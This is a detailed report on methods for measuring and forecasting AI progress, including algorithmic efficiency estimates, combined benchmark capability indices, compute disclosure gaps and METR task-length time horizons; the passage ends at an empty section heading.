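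Ho and colleagues gathered data, mostly from about 200 published papers, on more than 400 models tested on three standard collections of text. About 231 of these models had all the necessary information. The researchers compared around 90 versions of the formula by leave-one-out cross-validation, removing one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the result for the missing one. Their preferred version had an R² of about 0.91 on the models left out. This test is easier than predicting later years, because the fit still includes models published after the missing one.

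In the preferred version, effective compute from better algorithms doubled every 6.1 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Across all versions, the median was 7.5 months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. Ho and colleagues usually round the central figure to 8 months. Doubling every 7.5 months from 2014 to 2023 would multiply efficiency by about 22,000. Physical compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same period, so it accounted for a little under two-thirds of the total increase in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

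"Algorithmic progress in language models" also uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for an improvement by averaging over the orders in which its causes could have occurred. These attribute 60–95% of the performance gains to more compute and 5–40% to better algorithms. The algorithms' share shrank over time in the paper's examples, from 44% between a 2012 model and a 2016 model to 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its compute-equivalent gain was about 10, equal to nearly two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

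The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain of even 10,000 between two models in their data. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better training text, since both reduce the amount of text a model needs. When they removed the transformers, which roughly halved the data, the 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, so they couldn't tell from the remaining models whether algorithms had improved. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) adds that this type of estimate relies on a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

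### Separating compute from the date

Developers have used more compute almost every year, so fits with both compute and the date in them suffer from collinearity. As an invented example, suppose that the reducible loss of the best models falls by 30% a year while their training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. If all models from the same year used the same compute, any exponent would fit the data perfectly, and algorithmic progress would account for whatever compute didn't:

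| Assumed exponent on compute | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied algorithmic progress per year | 1.5× | 2.6× | 8.6× | 306× |

Some developers use much more compute than others in any given year, and this variation makes it possible to estimate the exponent. A co-author of the image-recognition study confirmed in the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that their method relies on such differences. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between scale and better algorithms makes their estimates less certain.

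Whitfill pointed out a problem with using this variation, which is that the formula wrongly assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. The opposite happens if good algorithms allow a company to stay ahead with less data. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible.

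To see how large the error could be, he took the real dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues and generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress, 45% a year. The fitted rate was only 16.5% a year when better algorithms tended to be used with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on his assumption about how much algorithms differ between developers, and he warns against taking them too seriously.

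He also compared β with its value in experiments, where researchers hold the algorithm fixed. The experimental value is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by β, Whitfill provisionally concluded that they overstated the rate about ninefold. With the correction, efficiency would have grown by about 12% a year instead of almost tripling, and because yearly growth compounds, the total gain would shrink from 22,000-fold to about threefold.

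A ninefold correction is probably too large, because the two values of β come from different formulas. Ho and colleagues left the irreducible loss E out of most of their fits, and this alone lowers the exponent. In the worked example above, ten times as much data reduces the loss from 2.58 to 2.33. A power law without E matches that fall with an exponent of about 0.045, although the true exponent is 0.28. Leaving out E shrinks the time coefficient in a similar way, so the ratio between the coefficient and the exponent needn't change much. Ho and colleagues report that including E made no practical difference to their doubling times. Whitfill himself says the two values of β could differ for many reasons besides selection.

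His general objection still holds, and a researcher who co-wrote the 2024 study accepted it. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the researcher called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The post also reports that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which had little effect. It adds that the confidence interval is wider with updated data, at 1.5 to 64 times a year around a central estimate of 3. The researcher still believes that efficiency improves several-fold a year, because other methods give similar results. For example, gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that estimates based on combined benchmark scores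 also vary widely.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. Neil Thompson, who led the chess study, is a co-author of both papers. The team ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which adjusts the model's parameters, and the method for representing word order.

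Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. Together they saved a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, the main design before the transformer. Multiplying the individual savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for other advances, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, raise the total to about 76, which is still roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

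Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more at larger scales. They treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) instead of a single number, such that the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match what the old one achieves with C. They then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to the reducible loss of each:

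| Design | Exponent on compute | R² |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 0.980 |
| Early transformer | 0.089 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 0.999 |

The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage increases. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at 2.5. The early and modern transformers have almost the same exponent, so the refinements since 2017 saved about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

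Extended to the scale of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3×10²² operations, these curves imply a total gain of 3,360. The parts multiply, so their shares have to be calculated from logarithms:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| 2020 to 2022 scaling law | 3.7× | 16% |
| All improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |

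Two changes therefore account for 88% of the total. If this is right, compute rather than time may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. Developers switched to the transformer once, but its advantage over the LSTM grew every year because they trained larger models. A formula that includes the date would make this growing advantage look like a steady stream of new discoveries.

It also means the rate of progress depends on the old method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at a constant factor of two.

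The estimate of 3,360 is much less certain than the close fits suggest. The largest models used about 2×10¹⁷ operations by the 6ND rule, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, with the losses measured at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Changing only the exponent widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million, but it also alters the predictions at scales where the experiments measured the loss directly. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still provide most of the gain. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, extrapolated to about 10²³ operations and arrived at more than 20,000. The LSTM curve is probably the weakest part of the calculation, because researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on scaling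 LSTMs.

Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain of 3,360-fold, 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues. They describe both figures as covering 2012–2023, but in Ho and colleagues' paper the 22,000 covers the nine years from 2014. Over eleven years, a gain of 2.83 times a year would come to about 93,000, which is 28 times Gundlach and colleagues' total. Some of the gap could be due to better training data and better tokens, which Gundlach and colleagues left out of their total as too uncertain.

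The older data aren't enough to determine whether better methods changed the exponents. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time or between designs, and these predicted the held-out models almost as well as their preferred version, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. The Epoch AI post describes the idea of scale-dependent gains as convincing but incomplete. Its author argues that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data would explain this more easily.

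How researchers find better algorithms also affects whether algorithms would keep improving if compute stopped growing. Brundage noted that faster chips allow more experiments. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant argued that estimates based on time can't show what would happen if compute stopped growing, because finding new methods by trial and error uses so much compute. Another replied that researchers mostly test ideas in small runs and extrapolate. But a method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small run, so the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that small runs could miss some of the most valuable ideas.

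### From images to language

Comparing image recognition with language tests whether a model of AI progress transfers from one field of AI to another. The same kind of formula, with the same inputs, fits both. The estimated rates are also similar, but their uncertainty intervals are so wide that the true rates could easily differ by a factor of three.

The source of the improvement seems to differ between image recognition and language. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that better algorithms mainly reduced the need for compute rather than data. In language, the preferred fit attributed nearly all the algorithmic gain to more efficient use of data. Both results are uncertain. More than half of the image models used the same training set, so there is little variation in data from which to estimate its effect. For language, according to the Epoch AI post, small changes to the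 fitting procedure could attribute most of the gain to parameters instead, though the combined rate was more stable.

In 2023, before the rate for language models had been estimated, Epoch AI built the Direct Approach, a model to forecast when AI might transform the economy. It takes the image-recognition rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of 2.5), and multiplies it by a "domain transfer multiplier" to account for the difference between image recognition and the systems that might transform the economy. The multiplier came from a poll of Epoch AI's own staff, so it reflects their judgement rather than a measurement.

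The published distribution for the multiplier has a median of 0.66 and an 80% range of roughly 0.36 to 1.24. The median lowers the yearly gain from 2.5-fold to about 1.8-fold. Over ten years, ignoring the model's separate limit on total progress, the gain would be about 450-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The description's technical appendix uses a different starting rate, 0.55 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.4, which raises the median gain to about 2.3-fold a year.

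The later estimate for language corresponds to 0.45 to 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, depending on whether efficiency doubles every 8 or 7.5 months. Dividing this by the image rate of 0.4 gives a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2, near the top of the range. The staff could still be right, because they were estimating progress towards much broader abilities than predicting the next token.

One researcher on the image study gave reasons for expecting slower progress on broader abilities. Some gains on ImageNet, the standard image test, come from fitting the test itself and don't help with other images. A fixed test also gives researchers immediate feedback, which lets them try many more ideas. Ajeya Cotra had halved the older image-recognition rate in her forecasts of advanced AI for the same reason. The image researcher agreed with Cotra that some reduction was justified but didn't find halving very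 principled.

### Forecasting a training run in advance

Forecasting is easier when the training method stays the same. *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) reports a test with the Delphi language models, which all use one training recipe. The developers themselves forecast the loss of seven large runs in advance, with a mean error of 0.0182, equivalent to a change of less than 2% in perplexity. The largest of these runs used 333 times as much compute as the largest run available for fitting.

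Li and Liu modelled the same runs with TabPFN, a neural network trained on artificial tables to fill in missing values in new ones. They gave it the records of 81 smaller training runs and used it to correct the predictions of a scaling law. The mean error was 0.0093, but it rose from 0.005 at 10²¹ operations to 0.032 at 10²³. Without the scaling law, the error was 0.053, so much of the accuracy still came from the scaling law.

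They knew the results of those runs before they started. For a stricter test, they forecast a public training run that was still in progress, the Marin Hero Run, whose model has about 535 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. On 25 August 2026 they froze a forecast of its loss. It used four smaller runs and the first five measurements from the large one, which covered 3.84% of the planned training. By 24 September, 14 more measurements had arrived:

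| Forecast | Mean error on the 14 later measurements |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, with the early measurements | 0.0216 |
| Official scaling law, from the smaller runs only | 0.0576 |
| TabPFN, from the smaller runs only | 0.0788 |

All 14 measurements also fell within the forecast's 90% interval. But the official law did not use the five early measurements from the large run, and without them TabPFN did worse than the law. The improvement therefore came from the extra information, and a fairer comparison would have updated the law with the same measurements. On the Delphi runs, XGBoost, a standard statistical method, did about as well as TabPFN when both were given the first fifth of each run.

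The test was also less strict than a fully registered forecast. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived, and the only proof of the date is a timestamp in their own version-control system. The 14 measurements are neighbouring points on a single smooth curve, so they provide much less evidence than 14 separate runs would. The last measurement was a loss of 2.25 at 14.61% of the planned training. By 24 September the public log listed the run as crashed, so Li and Liu's forecast for the end of training, a loss of 2.03 with a 90% interval from 1.85 to 2.46, remains untested.

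## Combined benchmark scores: general capability against compute and release date

People who use AI usually care more about whether it can solve a mathematics problem or repair a program than about how well it predicts text. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with agreed scoring rules. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because it distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability. The first two GPT models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and strong recent models would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an early test of common sense. Most new benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

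A combined score avoids this problem by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a simple way to do this.

### From many benchmarks to one number

The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A logistic (S-shaped) curve then predicts the score:

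score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same type of curve as the Elo formula for chess, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once models reach that level, and shallower if the tasks range from trivial to very hard.

Suppose that models X and Y have taken an easy and a hard benchmark, and model Z has taken only the hard one:

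| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Model Z | not tested | 73% | 3 |

Converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), simplifies the formula to log-odds = α(C − D). The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. Each model's capability then equals its log-odds on the easy benchmark, which is 1 for X and 2 for Y. On the hard benchmark, their log-odds are about −3 and −1. One extra unit of capability therefore raises the log-odds by 2, which is the hard benchmark's steepness. Y's log-odds of −1 put it half a unit below the hard benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 2.5. Z's log-odds of +1 put it half a unit above that difficulty, at 3. The formula predicts that Z would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

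This example has five scores and five unknowns, so the fit is exact. The team estimated 253 quantities from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by minimising the squared errors. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks and used WinoGrande to fix the scale's zero and unit. They did not use release dates or training compute in the fit, so any relation between capability and those two inputs comes from the scores.

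Scores near 0% or 100% carry little information about a model's capability. On the easy benchmark above, a model with a capability of 5 scores 99.3% and one with a capability of 6 scores 99.8%, a difference that a few wrongly marked answers could hide. Nearly all models still score close to 0% on the newest benchmarks, and the team thinks the method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

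### How well one number describes a model

The formula has an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 0.71 on those with more than 25. The team also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, which did about as well in cross-validation. The data therefore don't show which curve is right, and the size of a "unit" of capability near the top or bottom of a benchmark is partly a matter of convention.

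Some of the remaining errors reflect specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench.

Developers might also train for the benchmarks they advertise, which would inflate the combined score. To test this, the team estimated models' capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and from benchmarks that none of them had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress at recent rates. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

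### The trend over time

From 2023 to 2025, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). In the paper, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The choice of benchmarks barely affects the rate, as the median was 0.54 when the team dropped random sets of them. The choice of period affects it more, and including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

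The team then ran a hold-out test, extending the trend as it stood in early autumn 2024 and comparing it with the models of the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, and every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The team deliberately chose this cutoff as the least favourable one. The test shows how a forecast can miss a change of method, but one cutoff isn't enough to estimate the usual size of the error.

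Epoch AI turned the method into a public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025. The index has different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit is worth about 24 points and the paper's trend is about 13 points a year. Some of the record-setting models are:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
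|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In early September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. This estimate therefore excludes the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in November, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists.

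The later scores allow a rough check of the paper's trend on new data. GPT-5 scored 150, so a trend of 13 points a year predicts a score of about 161 for the best model in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and its interval includes the prediction. This supports the trend over ten months, but it can't show whether the index measures the right thing, because the forecast and the outcome come from the same method.

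Epoch AI compares the 14 points with a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That gap may exaggerate the effect of reasoning, because the 6-point rate averages a nearly flat year with a much faster one. The best score for a non-reasoning model hardly changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The intervals are several points wide, so these yearly figures are rough, but they suggest that progress had sped up for other reasons as well.

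The timing supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI dates the acceleration, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The team's own search for a change in slope found a break in the same month. Both analyses use Epoch AI's benchmark data, which makes their agreement less convincing. When the team ran their search on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

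### How much compute a given capability takes

To estimate algorithmic progress, the team related capability to training compute with a semi-log formula:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is the training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family differ in size but use the same training methods, so b is constant and the slope of capability against ln(F) gives k. The average k across the families was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units.

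With k fixed, the team could calculate b for every model with known compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, a little over half the total trend of 0.55. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The range around that estimate is 1 to 50. The estimate of k depends on only twelve models, four in each family, and small errors in k change the result a lot because k is the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which gives a fourfold yearly gain, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a gain of about twentyfold. A lower k means that compute added less capability, so better methods must have produced more of the progress. The team had some doubts about the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

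They also tried other ways of separating methods from compute:

| Approach | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the three Llama families | 6× | 1–50× |
| k from all models with known compute | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| Comparison of models with similar capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

Pooling all the models gives a k of 0.22. This is probably too high because, as in the chess regressions, it includes some of the benefit of better methods. Adding the release date should correct for this, but release date and compute are collinear, which makes their effects hard to separate.

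Catch-up progress is how much less compute later developers need to match a level of capability that someone has already reached. To measure it, the team grouped models into narrow bands of capability, found the earliest model in each band, and fitted a line through later ones that used less compute than any before them. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because the first developer to reach a level has little reason to minimise compute, and later developers can copy its methods or train on its model's answers.

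Such comparisons are also very sensitive to timing. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This difference reflects choices the two companies made at almost the same time. Treating it as a monthly rate of progress would imply a yearly efficiency gain of about 240 million-fold (5¹²).

The central estimate of 6 is about twice the figure from studies of prediction error, although the ranges overlap widely. A higher figure would make sense, because benchmark scores also benefit from training done after the main run, such as training a model to reason, which may not improve how well the model predicts ordinary text. The formula assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The team had too few models to test this assumption, and the experiments with LSTMs and transformers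 suggest that it can be badly wrong.

### Does compute or the calendar explain general capability?

Earlier researchers tried to predict benchmark scores directly from compute. As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* recounts, David Owen found in 2024 that compute predicted scores moderately well, but that benchmarks where models had barely begun to score were especially hard to forecast. That year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced scores on many benchmarks to a few underlying components, which rose with the logarithm of training compute within some families of models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later pointed out that predictability also depends on how a benchmark turns answers into a score.

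*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) examined how much of the general component follows release date instead. It used scores as of 6 July 2026 from a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so the same model can appear more than once.

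Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. In an analysis with three factors, the main one accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the benchmarks share. An S-shaped curve in release date explained half of the variation in this factor (R² = 0.505), and a straight line explained almost as much (0.477). Release date can't explain the other half, which includes differences between models released at the same time. Trends in the best models hide these differences because they leave out the weaker models.

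Zhu then removed the date trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis on what remained. The main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Models that beat their contemporaries on one benchmark therefore still tended to beat them on the others, so release date alone doesn't explain general capability. The size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. The drop grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Zhu had set 15 points in advance as the threshold for a substantial effect and reported the 14.9-point drop as a narrow failure.

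### What happens when compute is added

For the 58 models with known training compute, removing the date trend cut the main factor's share by 16.5 points, but removing the effects of date and compute together cut it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests this is probably because later models are also larger, so date and compute explain much of the same variation.

That explains why compute adds little once the date is in the regression, but not why the main factor's share drops less when both are included. A regression on both inputs removes at least as much variation from every benchmark as a regression on date alone. But the main factor's share is a ratio, so it can still be higher after the regression on both. Suppose the main factor has 75 units of common variance and the other factors have 25. If the date removes 40 units from the main factor, its share falls from 75% to 58%. If compute then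 removes another 5 units from the main factor and 10 from the others, the share rises to 67%, although both have less variance left.

The difference between 16.5 and 9.3 points could also be noise, since the interval for the full group of 96 was 38 points wide. Zhu concludes that release date now plays the role that model size played in earlier studies. That may be true for forecasting, but the result is weak evidence that compute has stopped mattering, because release date reflects everything that improved over the same years, including compute.

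Using the same data, Zhu predicted scores on four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, holding back one benchmark at a time. Release timing and model scale together explained 46% of the variation in the held-out scores. The average of the model's other benchmark scores explained 77%, and three factors calculated from those scores explained 81%. The three factors did better than the average only with linear methods; with methods based on decision trees, the result reversed. The average score therefore contains most of the useful information about a model, and much more than its release date and size do.

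### Undisclosed training compute

The 58 models with known compute weren't a random sample, because many developers no longer publish how much compute they use. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, measured the resulting gap in public records up to 12 August 2026. This part of the audit uses the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, as its outcome measure. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

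Costa selected 62 systems. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. The published counts give the following breakdown:

| | Compute and time horizon | Compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The data include compute estimates for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both, so a model that relates one to the other can use only those seven. All seven are closed, and Costa notes that they are clustered in time.

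Whether a system's compute is publicly known depends on who developed it, how people can access it and when it came out. Every closed system from 2026 in the audit lacks a compute estimate. A formula fitted to the systems with known compute therefore describes open-weight systems and older closed ones, and would miss any change in the relation between compute and capability among the newest closed systems. That relation may no longer hold if, for example, companies now get more of their gains from training models to reason. Using it to fill in the missing compute figures would assume that it still holds.

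A known figure may also cover only part of the compute behind a model. Developers sometimes train a model on text or answers generated by another one, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* raises the possibility that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. The total for the final training run then leaves out the compute used for the other model, even though it contributed to the result. The paper's main estimate excludes models known to have been trained this way, but developers often don't disclose it.

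Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and its systems were selected for a particular analysis, so 7 out of 62 isn't an estimate for the whole field. Developers also have private records that may be far more complete. The pattern is still a serious problem for outside researchers, because adding more open-weight models with known compute wouldn't supply the missing figures for closed ones.

The audit found that the sources of measurements were similarly concentrated, with 52 of 71 quantitative results coming from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks and methods, so an error in the programme could affect many of them, and they provide less evidence than 52 independent measurements would.

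### Joining old and new versions of a benchmark

Long records are also less reliable because organisations revise their benchmarks. If the old and new versions use different scales, joining their results can create or hide a change in the trend. Costa checked this by comparing the scores of systems tested on both versions. A slope of one between the two sets of scores means the new version only shifts all the scores up or down, while any other slope means it also stretches or compresses the differences between systems.

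For seven systems measured on both versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, the slope of the logarithm of the new score against that of the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a trend that doubled every six months on the old version would double about every five months on the new one, for the same systems. The true slope may be higher, because the calculation ignores measurement error in the old scores, which usually biases the estimate downward.

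The choice of scale can matter even more. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.31 using percentages, 1.98 using the logarithms of the percentages, and 0.98 using log-odds. The last slope is close to one, which suggests that the scores differ by a roughly constant amount in log-odds. But MMLU-Pro has different questions and requires more reasoning, so even a slope of exactly one wouldn't prove that both tests measure the same ability.

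Combined scores account for some of this, because the formula uses log-odds and gives each benchmark its own steepness. But enough models must still have been tested on both versions. Costa calculates that with six or seven models in common, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from one only if the difference were at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models, or fewer if they were chosen to cover a wider range of ability.

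## Length of tasks AI can complete: a model with time as its only input

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an Elo rating or a combined benchmark score because it is measured in minutes and hours of skilled human work. It also has a true zero, so its doubling time is meaningful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The trend's only input is the release date. It doesn't include compute, data or research effort, which all grew over the same years.

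### From task results to a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

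An AI system then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives for it can be rearranged as:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is 12 hours, and METR's results imply a steepness of about 0.6:

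| Length of task | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 30% |

The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/s). For a system with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, this comes to about 70 minutes.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a system can work alone for 12 hours, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in January. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The people METR timed were also new to each task, so the task lengths are closer to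 the time a new employee would need than to the time needed by someone familiar with the code.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the systems that set a new record, and to draw a straight line through the points. This is the same as fitting

h = h₀·2^((date − start date)/T)

where T is the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so METR's method doesn't build in the exponential growth. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve on the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. It didn't fit a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously.

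### The choice of starting year

The doubling time depends heavily on where the fit begins. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
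| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR hadn't retested the systems from before 2023, so the first row combines old measurements with new ones. Only 11 record-setting systems had results on the new tasks, and the fit for the period since 2024 uses even fewer.

Progress seems to have sped up, but the strength of the evidence depends on which tasks are used. With the old tasks, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days, which includes the long-run figure of 196. With the new tasks, it was 107 to 161 days, entirely below that figure. The new tasks lowered the estimated task length for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes made the trend line steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. Costa's comparison of the two versions would predict about the same drop, since dividing 165 by his slope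 of 1.21 gives 136.

Until 3 March 2026, a penalty in METR's curve-fitting mistakenly made all the success curves slightly too shallow, which overstated the horizons of the strongest systems. Removing it lowered recent values by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table date from before this correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it makes a forecast date later by about one month at the fastest rate and two months at the slowest.

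The starting year matters much more. A working month is about 167 hours, and going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. The starting value is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many months after its release a one-month horizon would arrive:

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 89 days | Every 131 days | Every 196 days |
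|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 15 months | 22 months | 33 months |
| 12 hours | 11 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 66 hours | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |

With the central value of 12 hours, the arrival date is January 2027 at the fastest rate and February 2028 at the slowest.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) makes a similar extrapolation, fitting one line to data since 2019 and another to data since 2023. Its error bands come from resampling the AI systems 10,000 times, so they don't include the uncertainty about METR's tasks. It also follows METR's rule of leaving out systems with a horizon above 16 hours. Dropping systems because they scored too high can make the trend look slower than it is, though there are good reasons not to trust horizons that long.

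### How the first forecast did

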